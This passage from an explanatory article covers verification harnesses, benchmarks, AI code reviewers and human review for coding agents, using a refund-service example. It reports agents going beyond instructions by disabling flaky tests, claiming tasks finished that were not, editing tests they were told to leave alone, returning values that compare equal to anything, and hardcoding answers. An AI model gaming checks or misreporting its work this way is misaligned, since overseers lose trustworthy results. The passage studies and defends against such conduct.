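After making a change, the agent can call a single verification tool. The harness chooses which checks the tool runs based on the component's contents, without showing the agent the selection. For example, a `pom.xml` file activates the checks for Maven, a Java build tool. These checks, which Spotify calls verifiers, format, build and test the code. Many of them extract only the most relevant error messages from a failure and return a very short message on success. If a check fails, the agent repairs the code and calls the tool again.

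The harness runs all the relevant verifiers itself before a PR opens, rather than relying on the agent to do so. With Claude Code, one of the agents Spotify uses, a "stop hook" starts them when the agent tries to finish. If a verifier fails, no PR opens and the user sees an error message. Jarmak reports evidence for this precaution from a set of 1,750 agent runs. One model submitted work in every one of its trials, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

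After the other verifiers have finished, a language model compares the diff with the original prompt. Spotify added this judge because some agents went beyond their instructions, for example by refactoring code or disabling flaky tests (those that sometimes fail on sound code). Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected course in half of those.

Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so the veto rate doesn't show how many vetoes were false alarms or how many bad changes got through. The company reports that without these loops its agents often produce code that doesn't work, but it gives no figures. The verifiers also ran on only one type of Linux machine, so they could not yet check the iOS apps. On components with few tests, a change that does the wrong thing can still pass every verifier except perhaps the judge.

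### Writing a failure message

An agent can repair a fault more easily if the message identifies the rule, the input, the expected and actual results, and the place in the code. For the refund service, a message might look like this (the details are illustrative):

```
FAILED: refunds for a complete order must equal the payment
Input:    3 items, paid 1000 cents, returned one at a time
Expected: 1000 cents refunded
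Actual:   999 cents refunded
Location: refunds/split.py, line 42
Source:   refund specification, rule 4
If this rule conflicts with the specification, stop and report it.
Do not change the test.
```

Compilers produce most of this information automatically. dasith.me recommends rewriting the output of checks that don't, such as those that print only a cryptic stack trace.

The message must also distinguish faulty work from a faulty check. If the test database failed to start, the refund code may be fine, and an agent that receives "tests failed" may start changing code that already works. Jarmak similarly separates two questions about a check: whether it ran properly on the intended version, and whether it can tell acceptable work from unacceptable work. The harness should rerun a check that broke down and send the agent only real failures.

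Each result should also belong to one exact version of the code. In Jarmak's design, a failed version never changes. The agent's repair becomes a new version with its own identity and needs its own results. Otherwise, an agent could pass the tests, make another small edit and open a PR with results from before the edit.

### When to check and when to stop

Osmani argues that backpressure should exist throughout the loop and not only in a single review at the end. The refund pipeline could spread its checks like this:

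| When | Checks | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| After each edit | Types and lint rules on the changed files | The agent repairs the code before continuing |
| Before the agent may finish | Full build, unit tests, property tests | The harness does not open a PR |
| After the PR opens | End-to-end tests, plus the proof if the ledger changed | The PR goes back to the agent |
| At the merge | The same tests on the combined code | The change stays out of the shared code |
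| Every night | Longer random runs, mutation testing | The team gets a task to fix the code or strengthen the tests |

A new check should not block work until the team trusts it. dasith.me suggests running it in an advisory mode first, because everyone learns to bypass a flaky check that blocks work.

The loop also needs a point where the agent stops trying and asks a person. The simplest rule is a limit on attempts, time or money. The agent should stop earlier if the same failure returns after two different repairs, if each repair breaks something that worked before, or if it could pass only by changing a test or departing from the plan. The person should receive the latest failure, a short list of what the agent tried, and any conflict it found.

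Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the value of such an exit in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task and told agents to follow the written task, so an agent could pass only by cheating. In one version, built from real software projects, each task contained two tests that demanded opposite results. Letting agents submit repeatedly and get feedback raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

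Zhong and colleagues then told the agents they could end the task by flagging it for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option reduced performance on the original tasks relatively little, so it is worth including, but the harness still needs its own limit for models that don't use it.

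### How retries select for work that fools the checks

Suppose an attempt at a task is right 60% of the time, and the checks pass every right attempt and a fifth of the wrong ones. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) Out of 100 attempts, the checks accept 60 that are right and 8 that are wrong, so about 12% of the accepted work is wrong. On a harder task, where an attempt is right only 20% of the time, they accept 20 right attempts and 16 wrong ones, so about 44% of the accepted work is wrong. In general, the wrong share of accepted work is

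(1 − *q*) × *f* / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *f*],

where *q* is the chance that an attempt is right and *f* is the share of wrong attempts that pass.

If the attempts are independent, retrying does not change this share for a given task, but it changes which tasks get through. With 50 tasks of each kind and one attempt per task, the checks accept 52 results, 12 of them wrong, and the other 48 tasks go to a person. If the agents retry until everything passes, the checks accept all 100 results, 28 of them wrong. Most of the extra errors come from hard tasks that a person would otherwise have seen.

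The number of attempts is therefore useful to a reviewer, and the harness should record it in the PR. In this example, a result that passes on its first attempt is wrong 23% of the time, compared with 38% for one that first passes on its fourth.

Real attempts are not independent, because the agent reads the failure messages. These can raise *q* by helping the agent fix real faults, but they can also raise *f* by showing it what the checks look for. If half of the wrong attempts at the harder task passed instead of a fifth, two-thirds of the accepted work would be wrong. If better checks let only one wrong attempt in twenty pass, the wrong share would fall to about 17%.

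*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents work towards tests they can see. Agents were given 30 programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature separately. Hidden tests combined those features the way real users would, without adding requirements. For a database, a visible test might group some records, and a hidden one might join two tables and then group the result.

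The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. For tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, with a program passing all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

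Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated. They apply the term too broadly. It clearly fits one agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which looked up the answers to the tests in a table, but many other failures came from features that did not share information properly and may be ordinary bugs. Either way, the result is the same for a team that relies on the visible tests. There is less support in the experiment for the idea that keeping the best-scoring attempt widens the gap. This strategy produced the largest gap of the three tested with the coding agent Codex, but a different one did with another agent, OpenCode.

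### How much wrong work passes

The best-known measurement of weak tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. It counts an issue as solved if the agent's patch (its set of code changes) passes the project's own tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

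In one issue, a program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion still passed. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

The 19.78% figure probably overstates the share of patches that fail to do what the issue asked. The new tests came partly from the official fix, so some checked for details that other correct fixes need not share. Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them before calculating their main results. They call 53 out of 500 a false-rejection rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that it is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of valid patches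 rejected.

Some overly strict tests may have survived the correction. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, studied 90 of the patches, all for the web framework Django, and counted 55 as wrong after correcting the labels. An AI model then judged that for 32 of the 55, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the failed test checked. A small sample from one project can't establish that this proportion holds for the whole benchmark, but if it did, fewer than one in ten passing patches would clearly violate the issue's requirements.

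The refund team could make the same mistake by writing its tests from finished code. If that code adds the spare cent to the last refund, a test may require the cent to be there, even though the company only cares about the total. The team would then reject a correct change that adds the cent to the first refund.

Tests that agents write can be weaker still. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in PRs from five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained a weak check of the result or no explicit check. A weak refund test, for example, might call the function and confirm only that it returns something. The number of tests an agent adds is therefore a poor measure of how well they protect the code.

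*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents made to speed up software. In most of the accepted changes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. Nine of 30 accepted changes brought no significant improvement or made the program slower on its main workload. Nearly half altered the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

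Code can pass good tests and still be unsuitable for a project. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 PRs written by agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have merged 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for that rate, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent PRs that passed the tests.

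Some rejections concerned style or the project's standards. Others were for PRs that broke other code or did not solve the problem, so the tests had missed real faults. But METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, and the maintainers could not run the usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now about a year old. The result is good evidence that code can pass tests without being ready to merge, but weak evidence about how often this happens with current agents.

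In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to turn maintainers' standards into checks. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and listed what would make them refuse a change. A solution that broke any essential condition scored zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested in June 2026, scored 51.8% over all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition, which produced the benchmark, sells a coding agent. It also selected difficult tasks, so the scores don't estimate how often everyday pull requests are acceptable.

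One task shows why some of this judgement can't come from tests. Claude Opus 4.8 had to route all warnings through a new function, but it used the function only for the first line of each long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The printed text is the same as if every line went through the function, but if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first lines will move.

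Other standards are easy to automate. Lu and colleagues limit which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add. In the refund pipeline, such a check would reject a change to the confirmation email if it also rewrote the ledger.

### Agents that change or evade the tests

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes tampering, in which an agent changes the material used to check its work, from overfitting, in which it writes code that works only for the tests it can see. Changing the expected refund from $10.00 to $9.99 is tampering. An agent overfits if it makes the code return $10.00 whenever there are three items, without otherwise changing the rounding.

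In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks where Zhong and colleagues had changed one expected test result in a real software project, but on only 2.9% of similar tasks built from short programming puzzles. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, even though they were told not to. GPT-5 and o3 used more methods, including values that compared as equal to anything and functions that returned different results depending on how many times the tests had called them.

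These rates come from models that have since been replaced, on tasks with no legitimate way to pass. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) found that current models rarely tried to cheat on easy problems, but that more models tended to try on harder ones. The risk is therefore probably highest on tasks where honest attempts fail most often and the agent retries most.

The wording of the instructions also affects how often agents cheat. On the puzzle tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict prompt.

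*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that can see one another's work. Each programming task contained one faulty test, and the instructions forbade writing code to satisfy it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated by writing such code anyway. In one experiment, adding a sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 cases to 30 of 68. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

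Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. In a separate experiment, a warning from another agent that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show how cheating spreads but not how often it starts in ordinary work. The refund team still has good reason to keep rejected code out of the files that its three coding agents share, and to repair a faulty test as soon as an agent reports it.

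### Protecting and strengthening the tests

The most direct defence is to store the tests where the agent cannot change them. The agent can still be allowed to read them, and the harness can restore a protected copy before each run. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, this protection preserved the agents' performance on legitimate tasks and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop agents from writing code to fit the tests they could read. The protection should also cover the other material that *The Verification Horizon* lists, such as sample data, stored expected outputs and the markers that tell the harness to skip a test.

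Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made the agents worse at legitimate tasks because they had less to work from. A team can show the agents some tests and hide others. The refund agents could see separate tests for partial refunds, gift cards and discounts, while a hidden test returns one item from a discounted order paid for partly by gift card. When the hidden test fails, the message should give the broken rule but not the exact input. Otherwise the agent would learn the test within a few retries and could write code for that case alone.

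Some changes to tests are legitimate because the intended behaviour has changed. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that PRs written with agents were less likely than human ones to modify or delete existing tests, so outdated tests may be a more common problem in everyday work than deleted ones. Agents should therefore be able to propose changes to tests, but not approve them. The harness can put these proposals in a separate diff for a person to review before the code. A reviewer is much more likely to notice a change from $10.00 to $9.99 in a five-line diff than in a 600-line one. *Testing with Coding Agents* also suggests checking whether a modified test still compares anything with an expected result, and which code new tests exercise.

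For a bug fix, the harness can run the agent's new tests on the old code. Lu and colleagues require these tests to fail there, because a test that passes with or without the fix is no evidence that the fix works. This check takes one extra test run and would have caught many of the uninformative tests in *Merged, Not Measured*.

Mutation testing applies a similar idea to the whole test suite. A tool puts small deliberate errors, called mutants, into the code and runs the tests on each one. In the refund function, it might remove the check for an earlier refund, or round up instead of down. If the tests still pass, they would also miss that error in an agent's work. A team can also plant faults to test an entire gate, including its human reviewer.

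Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is the more common measure of a test suite, but it reveals less because a test can run a line without checking what it does. When Yu and colleagues added tests to reach more of the relevant code, the number of benchmark tasks where they could reject at least one previously passing patch rose only from 190 to 198. The number rose to 251 after they used an AI model to write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to reject those.

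Suppose the tool makes 40 mutants of the refund function and the tests detect 32. A person, or an agent whose work a person checks, has to examine the other eight. Two may behave exactly like the original and need no test. The remaining six show where the tests are weak, and the team should start with those that could pay a refund twice. A high score does not show that the tests enforce the right rule. If the tests wrongly require store credit, they will catch a mutant that returns the money to the customer's card, and the tool will count that as a success.

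## What AI reviewers catch and miss

Even a strong test suite enforces only the rules somebody thought to test. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and reports what looks wrong with it, so it can find faults that no test covers. For example, it might notice that a refund function never checks whether the order has already been refunded. But it can also miss faults or object to sound code. A team needs to know how often it makes each mistake before deciding how much power to give it.

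### How an AI reviewer works

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that the internet company runs on its engineers' code changes. In the first version, engineers gave a model the diff and asked it to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that did not exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it.

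The current version uses up to seven reviewing agents, each checking one subject, such as security or performance. Their instructions list what to ignore, for example theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The agents receive the changed files, the description of the change, the comments on it and the findings of earlier reviews. They can also open other files and search the codebase.

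Each agent returns findings with a severity. A critical finding is one that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit, a warning is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and a suggestion is an optional improvement. A coordinating agent removes duplicates and speculative findings, checks doubtful ones against the source code, and posts a single comment. It then gives a verdict according to fixed rules:

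| Findings | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Suggestions, or some warnings with no risk to production | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier AI approval |
| A critical finding, or another risk to production safety | Block the merge |

Cloudflare deliberately biases its AI reviewer towards approval, so one warning in an otherwise clean change does not block it. A human reviewer can override the verdict by commenting "break glass", and the system records the override. Other tools only comment and leave approval to a person.

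To evaluate an AI reviewer's comments, a team needs to know how many real bugs they describe and how many of the comments are worth reading. Evaluating its verdicts requires the rates of false passes and false alarms.

### How many known bugs the comments describe

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested comments with CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 review tasks, 1,000 from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two proprietary ones at a large company. Each task is a PR containing a bug that people later confirmed. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other half, the bug was merged, and the researchers traced a later fix back to the PR that introduced it. They checked 40 tasks by hand and judged 37 valid.

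The reviewing agent receives the repository as it stood at the time, the diff, and the PR's title and description. Nobody tells it there is a bug. It writes a list of findings ranked by severity, and three AI models vote on whether any finding describes the known bug. The main score is the share of tasks where the bug appears among the first five findings.

The best agent on the open-source tasks, Claude Opus 5, scored 71.9%. It named 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the merge and 64.2% of those they had found afterwards. The second figure is more useful to a team that already has human reviewers, because those bugs had escaped human review. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Scores have risen quickly, from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading Claude model in February 2026, to 71.9% for Opus 5 in July.

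Yang and colleagues also report that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure follows from how they built the benchmark. By definition, people had caught every bug in one half of the open-source tasks, and the agent caught 64.2% of the bugs in the other half, so the total is 50% + 32.1%. The calculation leaves out bugs that nobody has ever found.

Scores on the proprietary code were up to 25.5% lower. About a fifth of the gap arose because a reviewer could see the bug in the diff alone in only 22.8% of the proprietary tasks, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models also lacked the specialised knowledge that private projects require. The owner of a private payment service can therefore expect results closer to those on the proprietary code.

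CRBugBench measures recall, the share of known bugs that a reviewer finds, but not false alarms. Every task contains a bug, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent objects to a sound PR. The scoring also ignores findings that don't match the known bug. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, and the unmatched ones could be real bugs, trivial remarks or mistakes. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to be more comprehensive, its score rose by 5.8 percentage points. Its findings per review also rose, from 2.8 to 4.7, and a person or another agent would have to deal with the extra ones.

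### Which bugs reviewers miss

Yang and colleagues estimated how properties of a change affected the odds of finding the bug (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it). The odds were lower for larger diffs and for PRs that mixed source code, tests and configuration. They were about half as high for PRs that fixed another bug as for PRs that added a feature. The researchers suspect that the agent focuses on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what the fix might have broken. Programming language and repository size had no significant effect.

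The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. The double refund caused by retries in both the refund function and the support screen is therefore hard to catch, especially if the two changes arrive in separate PRs. Severe bugs were easier to find than minor ones, and usability problems were harder to find than functional faults. Compared with the agents, people were relatively good at spotting maintainability problems and relatively poor at spotting severe bugs.

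In most misses, the AI reviewer opened the faulty file but didn't recognize the bug. Across the six large frontier models in the test, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but named the bug in only 56.2%. They spent about three-quarters of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code more often than the GPT models, which helped it find a few bugs that the others missed. In one task, it installed the build tools and showed that the finished package lacked a required library.

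Some agents also accepted the author's account of the code. In one task, every model endorsed a faulty condition because the PR description and a code comment described the intended behaviour. In the refund service, a comment such as "total refunds cannot exceed the payment" could lead a reviewer to overlook that nothing enforces the limit.

This complicates Osmani's (2026) proposal in *Agentic Code Review* that coding agents record in the PR what they were trying to do and which options they rejected. Such a record saves a human reviewer from reconstructing the intent, but an AI reviewer may treat it as evidence that the code works. The harness could first ask the AI reviewer for findings based only on the owner's request and the code, then show it the coding agent's explanation. Yang and colleagues did not test this order.

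### When the reviewer must decide

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review their 90 Django patches, all of which had passed the benchmark's own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The reviewer received the issue and the patched code, could write and run tests, and had to return a pass or a fail.

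| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% |

All three models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches at every effort setting. More effort helped each model, although Opus gained little beyond the medium setting. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without producing any reasoning, and six of them were wrong. Whenever any of the models reviewed a patch without reasoning, it accepted the patch.

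The reviewers described a defect in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. For 36 of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at high effort described the defect that the failing test had exposed, but it rejected only 22 of those 36. A harness that uses only the verdict would discard the warnings about the other 14.

Knowing the official fix did not appear to help Opus. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its reasoning drew on its memory of that fix, and 46% otherwise. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the patches in those cases may also have been harder to judge.

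The labels "wrong" and "correct" come from the stronger SWE-ABS tests and are open to dispute. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of the 90 labels after collecting the reviews. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the issue may not have required the tested behaviour. An AI model judged that the issue clearly required it for only six patches. Opus at high effort accepted one of those six, but six patches are too few to establish a rate.

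Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 disputed patches and rejected 15. If all 32 are counted as correct, its acceptance rate for wrong patches falls from 45% to 35% (8 of 23), but its rejection rate for correct ones rises from 6% to 25% (17 of 67). Some of those 15 rejections may have been justified by other defects, but relabeling the disputed patches would not alone make this reviewer a reliable gate.

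Shen and Zhang also have an interest in the subject, since Shen develops Trust My Bot, an agent harness that puts an AI review gate on every push of new code, and Zhang is a member of the project. Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, drafted the paper and helped classify the reviews, and no person checked those classifications. The conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does not favor the product. But the sample covers one project and one family of models, so the 45% figure is only a rough guide for other code.

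### What remains after the gate

The effect of such a gate also depends on how much of the incoming work is wrong. The stronger tests rejected 16.7% of the Django patches that had passed the benchmark's original tests. Suppose 1,000 patches arrive with that share of errors, and Opus at high effort reviews them with the error rates in the table. It accepts 76 of the 167 wrong patches and 785 of the 833 correct ones, rejecting the other 48 correct patches. Of the 861 patches it accepts, 8.8% are wrong.

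To allow for the sound work a gate rejects, the earlier formula for the wrong share of accepted work becomes

(1 − *q*) × *f* / [*q* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*) × *f*],

where *q* is again the share of incoming work that is right, *f* the share of wrong work that passes, and *a* the share of sound work the gate rejects. Raising *a* from 6% to 9% changes the result only from 8.8% to 9.0%, because most sound work still gets through.

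This reviewer therefore reduces the share of wrong patches from about one in six to one in eleven. About a third of the patches it rejects are sound, so someone has to deal with its objections. If the work were harder and half the patches were wrong, nearly a third of those it accepted would still be wrong.

### How developers respond to AI comments

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group but had to deal with more than three times as many suggestions from AI.

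A rejected AI suggestion may still have identified a real problem. In a sample of 383 unadopted suggestions that someone had replied to, 28.7% were incorrect, but in another 24.0% the developer had fixed the code in a different way. The data end in November 2025, and current agents may do better.

People and AI reviewers also made different kinds of comments. More than 95% of AI comments reported a defect or proposed an improvement. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand the change, compared with 17% when they reviewed code written by agents. One reviewer asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" A similar question about store credit could have exposed the mistake in the refund plan. Developers adopted 75.8% of the suggestions in which human reviewers shared knowledge of the project, such as the new name of a class.

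Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives a much more favourable account of the company's own tool. Several agents search a PR for bugs, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest. Anthropic reports that the share of its own PRs receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. On PRs with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84% received findings, averaging 7.5. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

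Anthropic reported these figures itself, and it sells the tool. The 54% measures how often the tool or a person made a substantive comment, not how many bugs they missed. The figure for incorrect findings depends on engineers marking them, so it can leave out incorrect findings that engineers ignored. It also can't be compared with the 28.7% for open-source suggestions, because the open-source sample contained only suggestions that developers had declined.

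### Reviewers with the same blind spots

If the same model writes the refund code and reviews it, it may make the same mistake twice. For example, it may leave out the protection against double payment because it wrongly assumes that the payment provider ignores repeated refund requests, then miss the omission in review because it makes the same assumption. Osmani warns that when agents from one model family write, review and judge the code, they can confidently agree on the same error. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code.

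Shen and colleagues' results give a rough measure of how much two reviewers' misses overlap. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses were independent, they would have rejected about 42 between them. They rejected 34, so adding Haiku's review to Opus's caught five more wrong patches rather than the expected 13. Some of the overlap may come from disputed patches that both models accepted for good reason. Both reviewers are Claude models, so the comparison can't show how much a model from another company would add.

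Osmani recommends two differently built reviewers for high-risk changes, citing a trial of four commercial tools. v.j.k. describes the trial in *Best AI Code Reviewer in 2026?*. A small software team ran CodeRabbit, Sentry Seer, Greptile and Cursor BugBot side by side for three and a half weeks, and the tools produced 679 findings on 146 merged PRs. v.j.k., who collected and analysed the data, works for Sentry, which makes Seer, but has published the dataset. According to the figures Osmani quotes, the tools flagged 617 different locations in the code, of which 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, 6% by two, and none by all four.

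The lack of overlap does not show that the tools' differences helped them find more serious bugs. Two tools can report the same bug on different lines. The tools also looked for different things. Many of CodeRabbit's comments were about formatting and documentation, while Greptile concentrated on correctness. Nobody ran the same tool twice, so a second run of one tool might also have flagged many new locations. Nobody had a complete list of the bugs in those PRs either, so the trial can't show how many all four tools missed.

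CRBugBench compares combining several reviews by one model with combining reviews by different models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs within five comments, averaged over the two kinds of open-source task. Combining three reviews by that model raised the figure to 60.8%, and combining reviews by three different models raised it to 59.8%. Both combinations cost about three and a half times as much as a single review. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for more comprehensive findings raised the figure to 62.7% and cost slightly less than the original review.

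So variety brought no advantage within five comments, though the mixed group did slightly better on the first comment. The test of variety was weak because two of the three models came from OpenAI. Yang and colleagues also did not compare reviewers that used the same model as the code's author with reviewers that used a different one, so Osmani's concern remains untested. Choosing a different model for the reviewer is still a sensible precaution, since it need not cost more. But a team should not multiply two reviewers' miss rates as if they were independent. A different model also needs the owner's request, or it will miss the store-credit mistake too.

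### When an AI reviewer may block, advise or approve

An AI reviewer should be able to block a merge only when it can demonstrate a serious fault. For the refund function, it might submit a test case with two partial refunds that together exceed the original payment. The harness can run that case and block the merge if it reproduces the fault. The team can keep the case as a permanent test. This requirement is realistic because 216 of the 232 rejections in Shen and colleagues' work included an input with its output, or a command with its result.

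The finding must also include the requirement that the code breaks, because a demonstration proves only how the code behaves, not whether that behavior is wrong. In 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer had reported a real defect that the official fix also had.

A person should be able to override the block, and the harness should record each override so that the team can count false alarms. The right threshold may differ between tools. In the four-tool trial, the trial team judged six of Seer's 40 "high" findings wrong and none of its six "critical" ones. Six critical findings are too few to show that this category is reliable, so a new reviewer, like any new check, should be advisory until the team using it has checked its findings on their own code.

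All other findings should be advisory. The harness can send possible bugs to the coding agent and questions about intent to the owner. It should limit how many comments reach a human reviewer, since comments can steer where the reviewer looks.

An AI reviewer may approve a change without a human only if the change is small, has passed the ordinary checks, and would do little harm if it were wrong. Yang and colleagues similarly think their evidence supports skipping human review only for narrow, low-consequence PRs.

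The same kind of calculation as for the plan review shows whether a human review is worth adding. Suppose 8.8% of the changes an AI reviewer accepts are wrong, and a person would catch half of those in a ten-minute review. (The half and the ten minutes are illustrative.) If a mistake takes an hour to repair, the human review saves an average of 2.6 minutes per change, which is less than the ten minutes it takes. If a mistake takes 40 hours to repair, the review saves about 106 minutes. Human review is therefore certainly worth adding for changes to the ledger, but might not be for changes to the wording of the confirmation email.

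The harness must also withhold approval when a reviewer returns no valid verdict. Sonnet and Haiku returned 15 unusable verdicts in 540 reviews. In the four-tool trial, two tools reported problems through a "neutral" status, which GitHub displays as a grey square. The team nearly merged a failing PR because the square looked harmless among the green ticks.

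## Designing the human review so that bad changes are rejected

The case for human review of ledger changes was based on the assumption that a person would catch half of the wrong changes that got past the AI reviewer. A person who approves everything catches none of them, and their recorded approval makes those changes look safer than they are. How many a reviewer catches depends partly on three things the team can control: the size of the change, what the reviewer knows about its purpose, and whether an AI verdict is already on the screen.

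### Approval rates on agent-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written PRs in public projects between January and July 2025. The share of their reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest tenth. The share in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The PRs did not get smaller. Approval of human-written PRs in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

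Yu, Jia and colleagues think habituation fits these figures best, meaning that people look less carefully after many uneventful reviews. But they didn't measure whether the code was good. Agents improved during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more PRs because more of them were sound. The median time from opening a PR to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

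Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. They confirmed the rise in approvals but found no decline in how varied, specific or actionable the comments were. A team that looks for rubber-stamping in the wording of comments may therefore miss it.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a trend in the opposite direction. The share of merged agent PRs that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written PRs. Both findings can be true, because more PRs may get a review while each review becomes more lenient. The paper also found that for 40.1% of agent PRs, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agent PRs get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer,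 and less if not. In the refund pipeline, the owner is the right person to judge whether the feature does what the company wants, but a second engineer should review the code if the owner directed the agents that wrote it.

Some writers conclude that people should stop reviewing most code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human reviewers end up approving agent code without real scrutiny because the code looks correct, the tests pass, and scrutiny takes too much effort. It proposes that an independent agent review the code and that people step in only when the agent flags uncertainty or the change crosses a risk threshold. In *Code review is theater now*, Bristowe, whose employer Octopus Deploy sells deployment software, wants automated checks in the deployment pipeline to provide most of the assurance. He still wants people who can look at a system and see that the approach is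 wrong.

Both proposals leave people with the riskiest decisions, where approving a change without scrutiny does the most harm. Relying on an agent to flag its own uncertainty is also risky, since the best reviewer in Shen and colleagues' test accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Fewer human reviews may well be sensible, but those that remain must be good enough to stop bad changes.

### Large changes and fast reading

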